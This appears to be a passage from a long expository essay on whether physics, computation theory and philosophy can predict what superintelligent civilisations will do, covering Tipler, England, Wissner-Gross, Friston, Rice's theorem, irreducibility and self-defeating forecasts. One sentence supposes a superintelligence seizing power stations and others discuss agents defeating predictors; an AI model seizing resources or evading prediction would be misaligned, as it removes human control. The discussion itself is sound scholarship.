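Physicists also doubted the theory's physics. In 1994 the cosmologists George Ellis and David Coule questioned whether life could survive into the final stages of the universe's collapse. The collapse would tear atoms apart, so any computer would have to consist of elementary particles and gravity itself. Deutsch admitted that, without a theory of quantum gravity, nobody can say whether these have states suitable for computing. The discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating then made a collapse look unlikely.

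Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, conceded that his theory would be false if the universe's expansion accelerated for ever. But he argued that the laws of physics make this impossible and also guarantee the survival of life, which he had previously assumed. His argument begins with unitarity, the quantum version of determinism, under which no information is lost. Stephen Hawking had calculated that a black hole destroys information if it evaporates completely. All black holes would do so in a universe that expanded for ever, so Tipler concluded that the expansion has to stop.

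Tipler then argued that the collapse must have no event horizons. If horizons formed, the Bekenstein bound would force the universe's entropy down to zero, but under the second law of thermodynamics entropy cannot fall. In his view, a collapse without horizons is infinitely improbable unless someone steers it, and beings who needed such a collapse to survive would bring it about. He concluded that intelligent life would exist at the end of time.

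The cosmologist Martin Rees objected that he and many other physicists do not accept Hawking's argument. Hawking abandoned it in 2004. If the information escapes from a black hole as it evaporates, endless expansion breaks no physical law and the derivation fails at its first step. The last step is also weak. Steering would make a horizon-free collapse less improbable, but that is a reason to expect steering only if such a collapse is already guaranteed.

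Tipler also used unitarity to bring purpose back into physics. He argued that because the final state of the universe determines the present as fully as the past does, one can explain the present by what the universe is heading towards, and that the survival of intelligent life is one of its goals. But unitarity connects every possible final state with its own past. If the universe ends cold and empty, Laplace's intelligence could calculate backwards from that state just as well. Unitarity therefore gives no reason to expect one ending over another.

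To explain how the acceleration of the universe's expansion could stop, Tipler proposed that it is caused by the excess of matter over antimatter. Nuclear fusion releases only 0.7% of the energy in hydrogen, and he predicted that future beings, wanting more, will learn to turn matter into energy completely. As they use up the matter, the acceleration will die away. The matter has to disappear everywhere, but nobody from here can travel more than about 10 billion light-years. Tipler therefore concluded that other intelligent species must exist, roughly one in each region of that size, and that they will also convert their matter into energy.

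This version does exclude some conduct, such as a civilisation preserving its galaxies, but the evidence for it is weak. Tipler inferred that the other species exist from the fact that his theory requires them, and they would all have to make the same choice without any contact. To explain their choice, he made the "reasonable Darwinian assumption" that every intelligent species cares above all about survival. Deutsch had already given a reason to doubt such assumptions. People naturally avoid pain and seek food and sex, but it is hard to name an inborn behaviour that nobody has ever overridden for moral reasons. Some hunger strikers, for example, starve to death.

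In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch gave up the omega point, accepting that dark energy had ruled it out. He suggested that people might one day use dark energy to go on creating knowledge, more and more slowly, without end. The neuroscientist and journalist Bobby Azarian, in *Life Need Not Ever End*, cites the book for the view that nothing fundamental limits the creation of knowledge. This is a claim about what is possible, and leaves open whether anyone will create knowledge without limit. In 1997 Deutsch had inferred from the need for unlimited computation that the universe would collapse, so the discovery that its expansion is accelerating should also lower our confidence in that way of reasoning.

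A collapse can't be ruled out. Since 2024, results from DESI, a large survey of galaxies, have hinted that dark energy may be weakening. If it weakened enough and then reversed, the universe could collapse, but steering the collapse would still require someone who wanted to do it.

### Maximum power and dissipative adaptation

Other attempts start from thermodynamics and don't assume any particular fate for the universe. Alfred Lotka, an American mathematician and chemist, argued in 1922 that natural selection favours organisms that capture more energy than their rivals and put it to use. He reasoned that selection will tend to increase the total flow of energy through living things as long as some available energy goes unused. The ecologist Howard Odum later developed this into the maximum power principle.

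Maximum power is different from maximum efficiency, as a battery shows. If e is the fraction of the battery's energy that reaches the device it runs, the power delivered is proportional to

e(1 − e)

The power delivered is proportional to e(1 − e), where e is the efficiency, so it is greatest when e is one half. A device that draws energy slowly enough to reach 90% efficiency gets only 36% of the maximum power, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The maximum power principle therefore suggests that a civilisation would use energy fast and waste a good deal of it. The sleeping civilisations that Sandberg and colleagues imagined do the opposite, which physics also allows, because they want to get as much computation as possible out of each joule.

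The principle therefore rules some things out, and the evidence for it is mixed. Plants crowd into places where sunlight is unused, but sloths live on very little energy, and some microbes beneath the seabed may divide only once in centuries. If a defender can always reply that such creatures use as much power as their circumstances allow, the principle no longer rules anything out. The principle also depends on competition, so it gives no reason to expect a mind without rivals to maximise its power.

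In 2013 the physicist Jeremy England derived a more exact result about things that copy themselves. If g is the rate at which something makes copies and δ the rate at which the copies fall apart, then

Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln(g/δ)

where Q is the heat given off for each copy and ΔS the change in internal entropy, measured in units of k. If copying is a million times faster than decay and ΔS is negligible, Q must be at least 13.8 kT, about the cost of erasing 20 bits. This rules out any self-copying machine that runs cooler. But it is a minimum, like Landauer's, and does not imply that anything will try to produce more heat than it has to.

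England then proposed "dissipative adaptation". When an outside source of energy keeps driving a collection of matter, he suggested, the matter tends to drift into arrangements that absorbed and gave off a lot of energy while they were forming. A crude analogy is a ball on a shaking tray, which gets over a ridge only if it absorbs enough energy from the shaking, and then may not be able to get back. This tendency might help explain how lifelike structure arises, but it has exceptions. In later experiments, England and others found that swarms of simple robots settled into the least erratic patterns of movement, which need not be the ones that absorb the most energy. The proposal also does not cover agents that plan, such as an engineer who can foresee the result of absorbing more energy and decide against it.

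### Causal entropic forces

In 2013 Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a formula for intelligent behaviour itself. They suggested that an intelligent system acts so as to keep as many different futures open as possible. As *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) restates the idea, the causal path entropy S of a situation measures the diversity of the paths a system could follow from there within a time τ. The system then behaves as if a force were pushing it towards situations where S is larger:

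F = T∇S

Here ∇S is the direction and steepness of the increase in S, and T is a "temperature" that sets the strength of the force.

A corridor of five squares shows how this works. A walker has to move one square left or right at each step and cannot pass through the end walls. The walker has four possible two-step paths from the middle square, three from either square next to it, and two from either end square. If all the paths from a square are equally likely, S is proportional to the logarithm of their number, so the force pushes the walker towards the middle.

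Wissner-Gross and Freer reported several simulations in which this force produced behaviour that looked intelligent, although nobody had programmed a separate goal for each one. In one, a particle in a box moved to the centre. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes another, in which a cart moved back and forth to keep a pole hinged to it upright, because an upright pole leaves more possibilities open than a fallen one. In other simulations, discs used a smaller object as a tool and cooperated to reach something that neither could get alone.

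The physicist Hilbert Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the mathematics does not produce the reported results. The entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. If random jolts with variance ν move a particle along a line, the entropy of each step is

½ ln(2πν) + ½

The particle's position does not appear in this formula. So if the jolts are equally strong everywhere, as they are in the simulations, S is the same everywhere and the force is zero.

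Kappen added that the walls make no difference if things bounce off them perfectly, as Wissner-Gross and Freer said they did. In the corridor, for example, a walker who steps into an end wall would bounce back and stay on the same square. Every square, including the ends, would then have four two-step paths, so nothing would push the walker to the middle. If time is continuous, S becomes infinite, and one has to measure it relative to some standard motion that the 2013 paper did not specify. Kappen allowed that hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation examples, but not the particle or the pole.

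His criticism concerns the derivation. A programmer can still build a machine that counts its options and acts to keep them open, and such a machine might well balance a pole. *Entropically Driven Agents* describes agents that estimate S at their current position and move towards higher values, and reports that groups of them form patterns. These agents follow the principle because their designers built them to. A real pole on an unpowered cart falls over, since no force of nature acts to keep its options open.

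Physicists and computer scientists do not agree on what the principle means, either. Enrique Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, called its central claim "only partially true". *The Computational Theory of Intelligence* (2014) claims to reach a similar result by minimising entropy, although the two proposals may refer to the entropy of different things. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) treats the principle as a statement about our knowledge. Physicists who know nothing about the individual molecules of a gas give every arrangement the same probability, and someone who knows nothing about an agent's plans can do the same with its possible paths. On this reading, the principle is a rule for guessing what an agent will do when its plans are unknown, and an observer who learns what the agent wants should stop using it.

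As a claim about all intelligent agents, it excludes many everyday choices that reduce future options, such as signing a contract, having a child or spending savings. It also excludes a chess player delivering checkmate, which ends every line of play. The predictions may also depend on the time τ, which is open to choice. A civilisation might keep more options open over the next million years by leaving the Sun alone, but over ten billion years it might do better by removing some of the Sun's gas. An astronomer can't use the formula to predict which will happen without knowing how far ahead the civilisation looks.

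### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is meant to apply to anything that stays distinct from its surroundings, from a cell to a society. Such a thing has to stay within certain limits (a fish, for example, has to stay in water), so it will mostly receive the sensations that go with being within them. Friston argued that it will therefore behave as if it were minimising a quantity called variational free energy. In simplified form, this is

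F = −ln p(s) + D

where p(s) is the probability that the system's internal model gives to its sensations s. The first term measures how surprising the sensations are. D measures how far the system's beliefs about their causes are from the best ones it could have, and is never negative. A system can lower F by improving its beliefs or by acting so that the world matches its expectations.

Critics asked why a creature that minimises free energy, and so avoids surprise, would not sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. Friston and his colleagues replied that a creature that expects light and food would find a dark, empty room very surprising. That answers the objection, but it shows that any prediction of the creature's behaviour comes entirely from its expectations. A civilisation that minimises free energy will remove gas from the Sun or leave it alone depending on whether it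 expects the Sun to be smaller.

*Maximal Algorithmic Caliber and Algorithmic Causal Network Inference* (2020) makes the same criticism, starting from physics. It describes an intelligent system as one that evolves along paths for which a version of free energy is stationary, meaning that small changes to the path hardly alter this quantity. But an unintelligent system does this too, so the description is "just a restatement of how physics works". The paper adds that one has to look at an intelligent system's goals to learn anything specific to it.

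A result from supporters of the free energy principle supports the same conclusion. Under the principle, an agent choosing between plans minimises expected free energy, which depends partly on its preferences. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) shows that if those preferences carry no information and the agent's observations are unambiguous, this reduces to the maximum entropy principle, a rule proposed by the physicist Edwin Jaynes for drawing conclusions without assuming more than one knows. So an agent without preferences still has a rule for forming beliefs, but it has no aims. Many supporters accept that the free energy principle cannot be tested by itself and treat it as a framework for building testable models. It may be a good framework, but it does not supply the aims of a superintelligence.

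### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism is a movement that began on social media in 2022. Its supporters want technology, above all artificial intelligence, to advance as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who co-founded the movement under the name Beff Jezos, based it partly on work like England's. He and his co-founder argued that thermodynamics favours futures in which larger and more intelligent civilisations capture more and more free energy (energy that can do work), and that people should help bring such futures about.

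Azarian, who writes about the universe rather than the movement, carefully explains the physics behind such hopes. The second law allows order to grow, provided that enough energy spreads out as heat to offset it. Life on Earth has used sunlight to become more complex in this way for billions of years. Azarian also reports an argument by the cosmologist David Layzer that, as the universe expands, its maximum possible entropy grows faster than its actual entropy. If so, there will always be differences in temperature or density from which to draw energy. But if dark energy stays constant, the event horizon limits what any one civilisation can reach, so Layzer's argument does not imply that a civilisation would have an endless supply of usable energy.

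The stronger claim, that thermodynamics *favours* intelligence, has a respectable argument behind it, but the second law requires only that total entropy does not fall. Sunlight streaming into empty space satisfies it, as does a civilisation that decides to stay small. The argument compares the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,800 kelvin, with that of a civilisation that absorbs sunlight and re-emits the same energy as heat at 300 kelvin. Such a civilisation multiplies the sunlight's entropy by about 19, the ratio of the two temperatures, so if physical law favoured higher entropy, it might seem to favour such civilisations. However, a shell of dust at the right distance from the Sun would increase the entropy by the same factor without any intelligence.

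The claim is therefore compatible with any behaviour, unless it means that expansion is likely because expanding groups outcompete others. That argument relies on competition rather than thermodynamics. The movement's advice does not follow from the physics either. Deutsch cites David Hume's point that facts alone cannot logically imply what anyone ought to do. And if thermodynamics did guarantee the growth of intelligence, a movement to promote it would be unnecessary.

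### An open assumption about motives

Ćirković's conjecture that civilisations try to maximise their total number of observer-moments resembles these principles, but he offers it only as a working hypothesis and does not claim to derive it from physics. In support, he argues that a civilisation needs observer-moments to pursue any other goal. He adds that maximising them need only be one goal among several.

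Ćirković illustrates the conjecture with an imaginary civilisation whose astronomers believe that their universe will expand for ever at a slowing rate. Its members see no limit to how long they can survive, so they devote themselves to art and the quality of life and feel no hurry to colonise space. Then new observations show that the expansion is accelerating. If the civilisation wants as many observer-moments as possible, it now has good reason to start colonising early, before other galaxies move out of reach. Only its knowledge of the universe has changed, while its aims and the laws of physics are the same as before. So a forecaster who relies on the conjecture also has to know how advanced a civilisation's astronomy is.

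Ćirković also estimated the loss caused by delay. The stars of our local supercluster of galaxies give off at least 10¹² times as much light as the Sun. A future civilisation that could use a tenth of that energy for computing, at the present temperature of space, would lose about 5 × 10⁶⁹ bits for every century of delay. Dividing this by Dyson's figure of 10²³ bits for a human being, Ćirković got 5 × 10⁴⁶ lost human lifetimes. But Dyson's figure is for a single moment of consciousness, lasting about a second, so the loss is really about 2 × 10³⁷ lifetimes of 80 years. A civilisation that cared about this loss would still not wait.

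The conjecture rules out conduct that physics allows, such as staying at home for a billion years when colonisation would be easy. Our own civilisation, the only one we can observe, gives it little support. As people have become richer they have generally had fewer children, and in many rich countries the population would now shrink without immigration. Ćirković can accommodate this because he requires other things to be equal, but that qualification makes the conjecture harder to test. Still, because he states the motive as an assumption, a reader who rejects it can substitute another and repeat the calculation. For example, a civilisation that cares about the quality of its moments rather than their number may lose nothing from a century's delay.

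## Why knowing all the physics may still not give a prediction

Suppose the laws of physics are deterministic, and a forecaster knows them and has an exact physical description of an existing superintelligence, including its aims. The forecaster can still fail to predict what it will do, because the calculation may take too long or the superintelligence may learn the forecast and act against it. The forecaster is also part of the world they are trying to predict.

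### No method works for every program

If the superintelligence is a computer program, the forecaster cannot rely on a general checker, because no program can correctly report, for every other program, whether it will ever do a certain thing. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved this in 1953. His theorem covers every property of what programs do, rather than how programmers write them, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

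The proof can be sketched with one property, that of ever printing the word "drain". Suppose that a checker, D, always finishes and always correctly outputs "yes" or "no". A programmer could then write another program, C, which works as follows:

1. C makes a copy of its own text, which is a standard programming trick.
2. C runs D on the copy.
3. If D outputs "yes", C stops without printing anything. If D outputs "no", C prints "drain".

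The checker D is wrong about the program C in both cases, so no checker can be right about every program. To show the same for any other property of a program's behaviour, the programmer picks one program that has the property and one that lacks it, and makes C imitate whichever one contradicts D's answer.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, lists Rice's theorem among the results that bear on predicting intelligent machines. The theorem is about questions with no time limit. Anyone can find out whether a program prints "drain" within a million steps by running it for a million steps. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A machine with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, so if it runs without outside input for more than 2ⁿ steps, it has started to repeat itself. But even a computer with the mass of the Sun, running at Lloyd's limit for five billion years, could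 follow another machine through all its states only if that machine had no more than about 326 bits of memory, enough for about forty letters of text.

Rice's theorem is also a worst-case result. It rules out a single method that works for every program, but a particular program may be easy to predict. Even C is easy to predict for someone who knows about D, because they can run D on C and reverse the answer. Engineers who need to be sure what a program will do can keep it simple enough to analyse. Whether anyone could analyse a superintelligence would depend on how its makers built it.

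### Programs without shortcuts

An astronomer can use a formula to calculate where a lone planet will be after a million orbits, which saves the time of simulating each one. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of a software company, argued that many systems have no such shortcut, so the only way to learn what they will do is to go through every step. He called these systems computationally irreducible.

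His examples include cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. In rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white only if both its neighbours are black. With 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell in a white row grows into 11, then 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001. Given a suitable starting row, rule 110 can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. A formula that gave the billionth row directly from any starting row would therefore also be a shortcut for all sorts of other programs.

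If a superintelligence takes a year to reach a decision by an irreducible process, a forecaster with an equally fast machine also needs a year, and one with a machine ten times as fast needs about five weeks. People are unlikely to have the faster machine. But nobody has shown that all of a mind's decisions are irreducible, and some can clearly be predicted by a shortcut. For example, an observer doesn't need to repeat a strong chess program's calculations to predict that it will take an unprotected queen.

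In his own proof, Yampolskiy argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as intelligent. Since a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, he concludes that nobody can make such predictions.

The weak step in the proof is the inference that anyone who can predict a superintelligence's decisions must be equally intelligent. Someone who simulates a chess computer's circuits can predict its moves without being any good at chess. The proof is more convincing for people who have to reach the same decisions by their own reasoning, in time for the prediction to be useful. It also rules out only exact prediction of every action. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance, and notes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue knew it would try to win, even though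 they didn't know which moves it would make.

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that even irreducible systems can have predictable features. They used coarse-graining, grouping cells into blocks and looking for a rule that the blocks follow. In a very simple automaton, for example, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. If we group the cells into pairs, and count a pair as black only if both its cells are, the pairs follow the same rule, with one step for every two steps of the original. Someone who only cares about pairs then has half as many objects to follow for half as many steps.

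*Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) explains the test for a coarse rule. Grouping the cells and then applying the new rule must give the same result as applying the old rule and then grouping. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld report finding rules that pass this test for automata that are irreducible in full detail. Rule 110 was one of the automata that became simple and predictable.

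*Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10²⁵ air molecules in an office. Their individual paths become unpredictable after a few collisions, but the room's temperature and pressure are still easy to forecast. Leaving out small-scale detail in this way, called coarse-graining, helps only if the description keeps the fact that the forecaster wants to know. Whether the Sun loses a tenth of its gas is a large-scale fact, but it might depend on a small detail of some mind, such as how that mind settled one close decision.

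Systems that are not minds can be undecidable too. In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore described a particle whose motion through a specially shaped force field carries out a computation, with the digits of its exact position serving as the memory. No program can decide, for every starting position, whether the particle will ever enter a given region. In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda and two colleagues constructed an idealised, frictionless fluid flow with the same property. Both examples need infinitely precise positions, so the slightest disturbance would disrupt the computation. Still, a forecaster who knew everything about such a fluid could be unable to predict its behaviour, just as one who knew everything about a program could be.

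### An agent that does the opposite

Now give the forecaster unlimited computing power. The task is to write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper as a prediction of which number a machine will display a minute later. The machine reads the slip and displays the other number. If P is the forecast and A the number displayed, then

A = 1 − P

Suppose a forecaster must predict a machine's output by writing 0 or 1 on a slip of paper, and the machine reads the slip and outputs the other number. If the forecast is P, the output is 1 − P, so a correct forecast would require P = 1 − P. The only solution is one half, which the forecaster is not allowed to write. Both possible forecasts are therefore wrong, although the machine is deterministic and simple to build. A bystander who sees the slip can predict the output perfectly.

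Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that people can behave this way too. He called someone *contrapredictive* if surprising the predictor is worth more to them than the difference in value between their best and worst options. Suppose one option is worth 10 to an agent and another 7, and surprising the predictor adds 4. If the predictor expects the first option, the agent does better with the second, which is now worth 11. If surprise adds only 2, the second option is worth 9, and the agent chooses the first, as predicted.

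By this definition, a superintelligence that badly wanted the Sun's gas would not leave it alone just to prove an astronomer's prediction wrong. Surprise is much more useful in a war or a negotiation, where an opponent can exploit a correct prediction.

Scriven then argued that even a secret forecast can fail. Suppose the agent knows all the predictor's data and can calculate what follows from them before choosing. If the data implied a certain choice, the agent would work this out and choose something else. So the data either imply something false or don't imply any choice. Scriven concluded that no predictor can rationally predict the choice under these conditions.

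Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found that this argument tacitly assumes the predictor and the agent can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate what the agent will do, including the agent's own calculations, while the agent has to repeat the predictor's. Suppose each must perform twice as many steps as the other to finish. Then they can't both finish, because each would have to perform four times as many steps as it does. If only the predictor finishes, its forecast is correct, but if it doesn't finish, it can only guess.

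Scriven assumed that the predictor and the agent trying to escape prediction could both finish their calculations, but Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe this. They accepted that for every predictor there could be an agent with enough computing power to escape it. But Scriven wanted to show the much stronger claim that a single agent could escape every possible predictor. A superintelligence could probably reconstruct a person's secret forecast from the data the person used, but the person could not reconstruct the superintelligence's forecasts.

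A faster computer does not help if the predictor has to announce its forecast while the agent can still react. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, built their version of the problem around this condition. If U₀ is the state of a deterministic world at the start, it fixes both the forecast P and the action A:

P = g(U₀)

A = h(U₀)

A correct forecast also requires P = A, which makes three equations for two unknowns, so there may be no solution. An imaginary observer outside the world avoids this problem because their forecast is a third unknown that doesn't affect anything inside. If the forecaster writes 0 whenever it can't find a consistent answer, the outside observer predicts a 0 on the slip and a 1 on the machine. The forecaster can work this out too, but writing 1 on the slip would make its forecast false.

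Rummens and Cuypers concluded that determinism guarantees predictability only from outside the world. They did not take the problem as evidence of free will, since a simple machine can produce it. Some forecasts that affect their subject still come true. If a machine always displays the number forecast on the slip, either forecast will be correct. An astronomer's calculations affect Jupiter's orbit so little that the astronomer can ignore the effect.

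*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes how a prediction can interfere with the thing it predicts. This interference hardly matters for forecasting tides, but it matters a great deal in elections and stock markets, where people react to what others expect.

Philosophers still disagree about how serious the problem is. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that it has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst says that the problem is more serious than others have recognised and that their solutions are inadequate. The practical result for the forecaster with the slip of paper is the same on either view.

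### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Most people react to forecasts less drastically than the machine, and a forecaster can often allow for the reaction. Suppose a party would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll. Suppose also that some of its supporters stay at home when victory looks certain, so that each percentage point above 50 in a published forecast costs it half a point. If P is the forecast and p the result,

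p = 60 − ½(P − 50)

A pollster who publishes a forecast of 60 will be wrong, because the party will then get 55. But a published forecast of 56.7 will be right, because the party will then lose about 3.3 points and get 56.7.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and the economist Herbert Simon, writing in the same year, proved that under quite general conditions there is a forecast that will still be correct after people react to it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, writes the reaction as p = R(P), where P is the forecast and p is the result, and explains that it is enough for R to be continuous and bounded. The proof is simple when the forecast is a single percentage. If the forecast is 0, the result can't be lower than the forecast, and if the forecast is 100, the result can't be higher. If the result changes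 without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 100, the two must be equal at some point, which mathematicians call a fixed point.

The machine with the slip can defeat the forecast because it has only two outputs and jumps from one to the other. If it moved a pointer to 1 − P on a dial running from 0 to 1, where P is the forecast, a forecast of one half would be correct. Allowing the forecaster to announce a probability does not solve the problem for a machine with only two outputs. The machine could display 1 whenever the announced probability of a 1 was below one half, and 0 otherwise, so an announcement of 40% would always produce a 1.

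Even when a correct public forecast exists, it may be hard to find. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know R, which includes how far people will believe the forecast. His model contains "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. In a bank run, for example, depositors are trackers, and a forecast of failure can make even a sound bank fail. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

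Simon's use of the theorem was also controversial, and *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) set out to refute it. One difficulty is that votes come in whole numbers, so an election result cannot change perfectly smoothly. The resulting error is tiny with millions of voters but as large as it can be with one. A single superintelligence deciding whether to drain the Sun is more like one voter than an electorate, so the fixed-point results are more useful for predicting a large population of advanced minds than a single one.

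A forecaster can avoid the problem by keeping the forecast secret, as long as the agent can't work out what the forecast is. But acting on the forecast may reveal it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurer refuses to cover a driver with a bad record, and the driver realises what the insurer expects and takes more care. Similarly, a government's quiet preparations for a superintelligence to seize its power stations might reveal its forecast.

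### Predictors inside the world they predict

The forecaster may also be unable to get enough information. Ismael argues that determinism does not guarantee that a predictor inside the world could know enough. In a deterministic world, the total state determines what happens next, but a predictor's observations never amount to a total state. In a Newtonian world, however many past events the predictor has observed, there could be another body somewhere whose pull would change the outcome.

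In relativity, what happens here tomorrow can depend on light that has not yet arrived, as with Mary and the bright star. In Ismael's view, this removes the puzzle about an all-knowing predictor facing the contrary machine, because no part of a relativistic world can hold all the information such a predictor would need. For the same reason, a complete description of a superintelligence is not enough to predict its decisions, which may depend on information that has not yet reached it.

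In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) derived limits on inference that hold even with plentiful information and arbitrarily powerful computers. He described predicting, observing and remembering in the same way, as setting up a device to answer a yes-or-no question about the world and later getting its answer. He assumed no particular laws of physics, but did assume that the device is part of the world it answers questions about.

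The simplest limit is that no device can correctly answer the question "Will your answer be no?", because both yes and no would be wrong. A similar problem arises for two devices that try to predict each other. Suppose the first has to say whether the second will answer yes, and the second has to say whether the first will answer no. If the first answers yes and is right, then the second also answers yes, which wrongly predicts that the first will answer no. If the first answers no and is right, then the second also answers no, which wrongly predicts that the first will not answer no. So at least one of them must fail.

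This result assumes that people can set up each device independently of the other. If something always prevented these two questions from coming up together, there would be no contradiction. The result also concerns devices that must be right every time, so two predictors could still be right about each other in nearly every case that mattered.

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives a related result for *strong inference*, which roughly requires one device to work out what another would answer, however the other is set up. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if they are not independent. If one device can strongly infer a second, and the second a third, then the first can strongly infer the third. A superintelligence might therefore be able to predict every person in this way, while no person could predict it. Of two superintelligences,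 at most one could predict the other in this way.

### Predicting one's own choice

An astronomer might try asking a superintelligence what it will do to the Sun. If the superintelligence is still deciding, it may have no useful answer to give. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that people should not assign probabilities to their own options while they are deliberating, although other people can.

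*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) explains one argument for this view, which starts from bets. Philosophers often measure how likely someone thinks an event is by the odds at which they would bet on it. Suppose a diner is choosing between red and white wine, and somebody offers a ticket for £50 that pays £100 if the diner orders red. Unless the diner strongly prefers white, they should buy the ticket, order red and keep the £50 profit. They would do much the same if the ticket cost £80, so the price they would pay doesn't measure how likely they thought they were to order red.

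Levi also argued that deliberation would become pointless if rational people assigned probabilities to their own options. He reasoned that they would have to be certain of choosing rationally, and so would regard only the best options as possible. The rules of rational choice would then have no options to exclude.

Hájek disagreed in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). Rational people need not be certain that they will choose rationally, and even those who are certain may not yet have worked out which option is best. A diner who is still deciding can sensibly think that ordering red wine is more likely than ordering red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than drinking petrol. Someone torn between two job offers may reasonably think they are more likely to accept one of them after that employer adds $10,000 to the salary.

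Hájek's examples make it hard to argue that such probabilities are impossible or always irrational. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi makes the more modest claim that they play no useful part in deciding what to do. Both could be right, since a probability that doesn't help the diner choose might still interest the waiter. Similarly, if an undecided superintelligence reported a 70% chance that it would drain the Sun, an astronomer could use that figure as evidence, but it might change as the superintelligence kept thinking.

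Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, considers the claim that if an agent is free to choose, even an outsider with full information about the agent and its situation can't always predict its action, although the agent does not choose at random. The contrary machine shows how prediction can fail when the agent learns the forecast, but it gives no reason to think that a forecast must fail when the agent never learns it.

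### Limits on people and limits on every predictor

Many of the obstacles to predicting a superintelligence come from the limits of human ability. People probably couldn't simulate it before it acted, or stop it from working out their secret forecasts. Another superintelligence with an exact copy of its program, the same incoming information and a faster machine could run the copy ahead of the original to see what it would decide. If people could build and trust such a predictor, they might learn what the first superintelligence was about to do without understanding why.

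Even that predictor could not find a method that predicts what every program will do, or know about events whose light had yet to arrive. If it had to announce its forecast to an agent able and determined to do the opposite, it would be wrong, however intelligent it was. These limits apply to any predictor inside the world, but only in particular circumstances. None of them prevents a person from predicting that a superintelligence playing chess will probably take an unprotected queen.

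## Predicting an agent from its goals

We can predict that a chess program will take an unprotected queen by assuming what it is trying to do, without using any physics. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared this method with two others, using a chess computer as his main example.

### Dennett's three stances

Someone who takes the *physical stance* works out what an object will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. Laplace's intelligence does this for the whole universe. Dennett (1981) remarked in *True Believers* that a cook does it too when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long.

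Someone taking the *design stance* ignores an object's materials and assumes that it will work as its makers intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This approach fails when the object breaks down. To predict what an alarm clock will do when full of liquid helium, one has to go back to physics.

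A forecaster who takes the *intentional stance* treats the object as a rational agent. The forecaster works out what the agent ought to believe, given what it has been able to find out, and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, it will go to the cheese, and one can predict this without having studied mice. Dennett applied the method to people, clams and thermostats. He thought the forecast did not depend on whether a chess computer really has beliefs, because the calculation is the same if one calls them stored information.

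Predicting a system's behaviour from its goals requires assumptions about those goals, about constraints such as the rules of chess, and about what information the system has. It also requires assuming that the system is good at working out what to do. Dennett called these predictions "very precarious", since any of the assumptions may be wrong. But by 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for their designers to predict in any other way.

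A forecaster has to identify an agent's goals before using them to predict its behaviour. For people, Dennett started with a familiar list that includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. He thought that a visitor to a distant planet could also attribute goals to creatures quite unlike us. If they had evolved by natural selection, they would mostly act in ways that helped them survive and reproduce, so the visitor could find out what was dangerous or useful to them and start predicting. A superintelligence built by engineers would not have this history. It might want to survive, but a forecaster would need some other reason to think so.

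### Martians on the stock exchange

In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett uses imaginary Martians to test whether goals are only a convenience for forecasters who can't do the physics. The Martians see clouds of particles where we see brokers and sell orders. They are such good physicists that they can predict the closing Dow Jones average days in advance, without needing to suppose that anybody believes or wants anything.

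This was awkward for Dennett, who held that a believer is a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains that he had already excluded lecterns. We can predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to, but we can predict this just as well from physics, so he did not count it as a believer. By the same test, human beings would not be believers to a Martian.

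Dennett answered that the Martians would miss something real. A broker can place an order by speaking, typing or signing a form. The particles move differently in each case, but the market reacts in the same way. The Martians could calculate each case separately, but they would not see what the cases have in common, or know that the price would have been the same if the broker had used another method.

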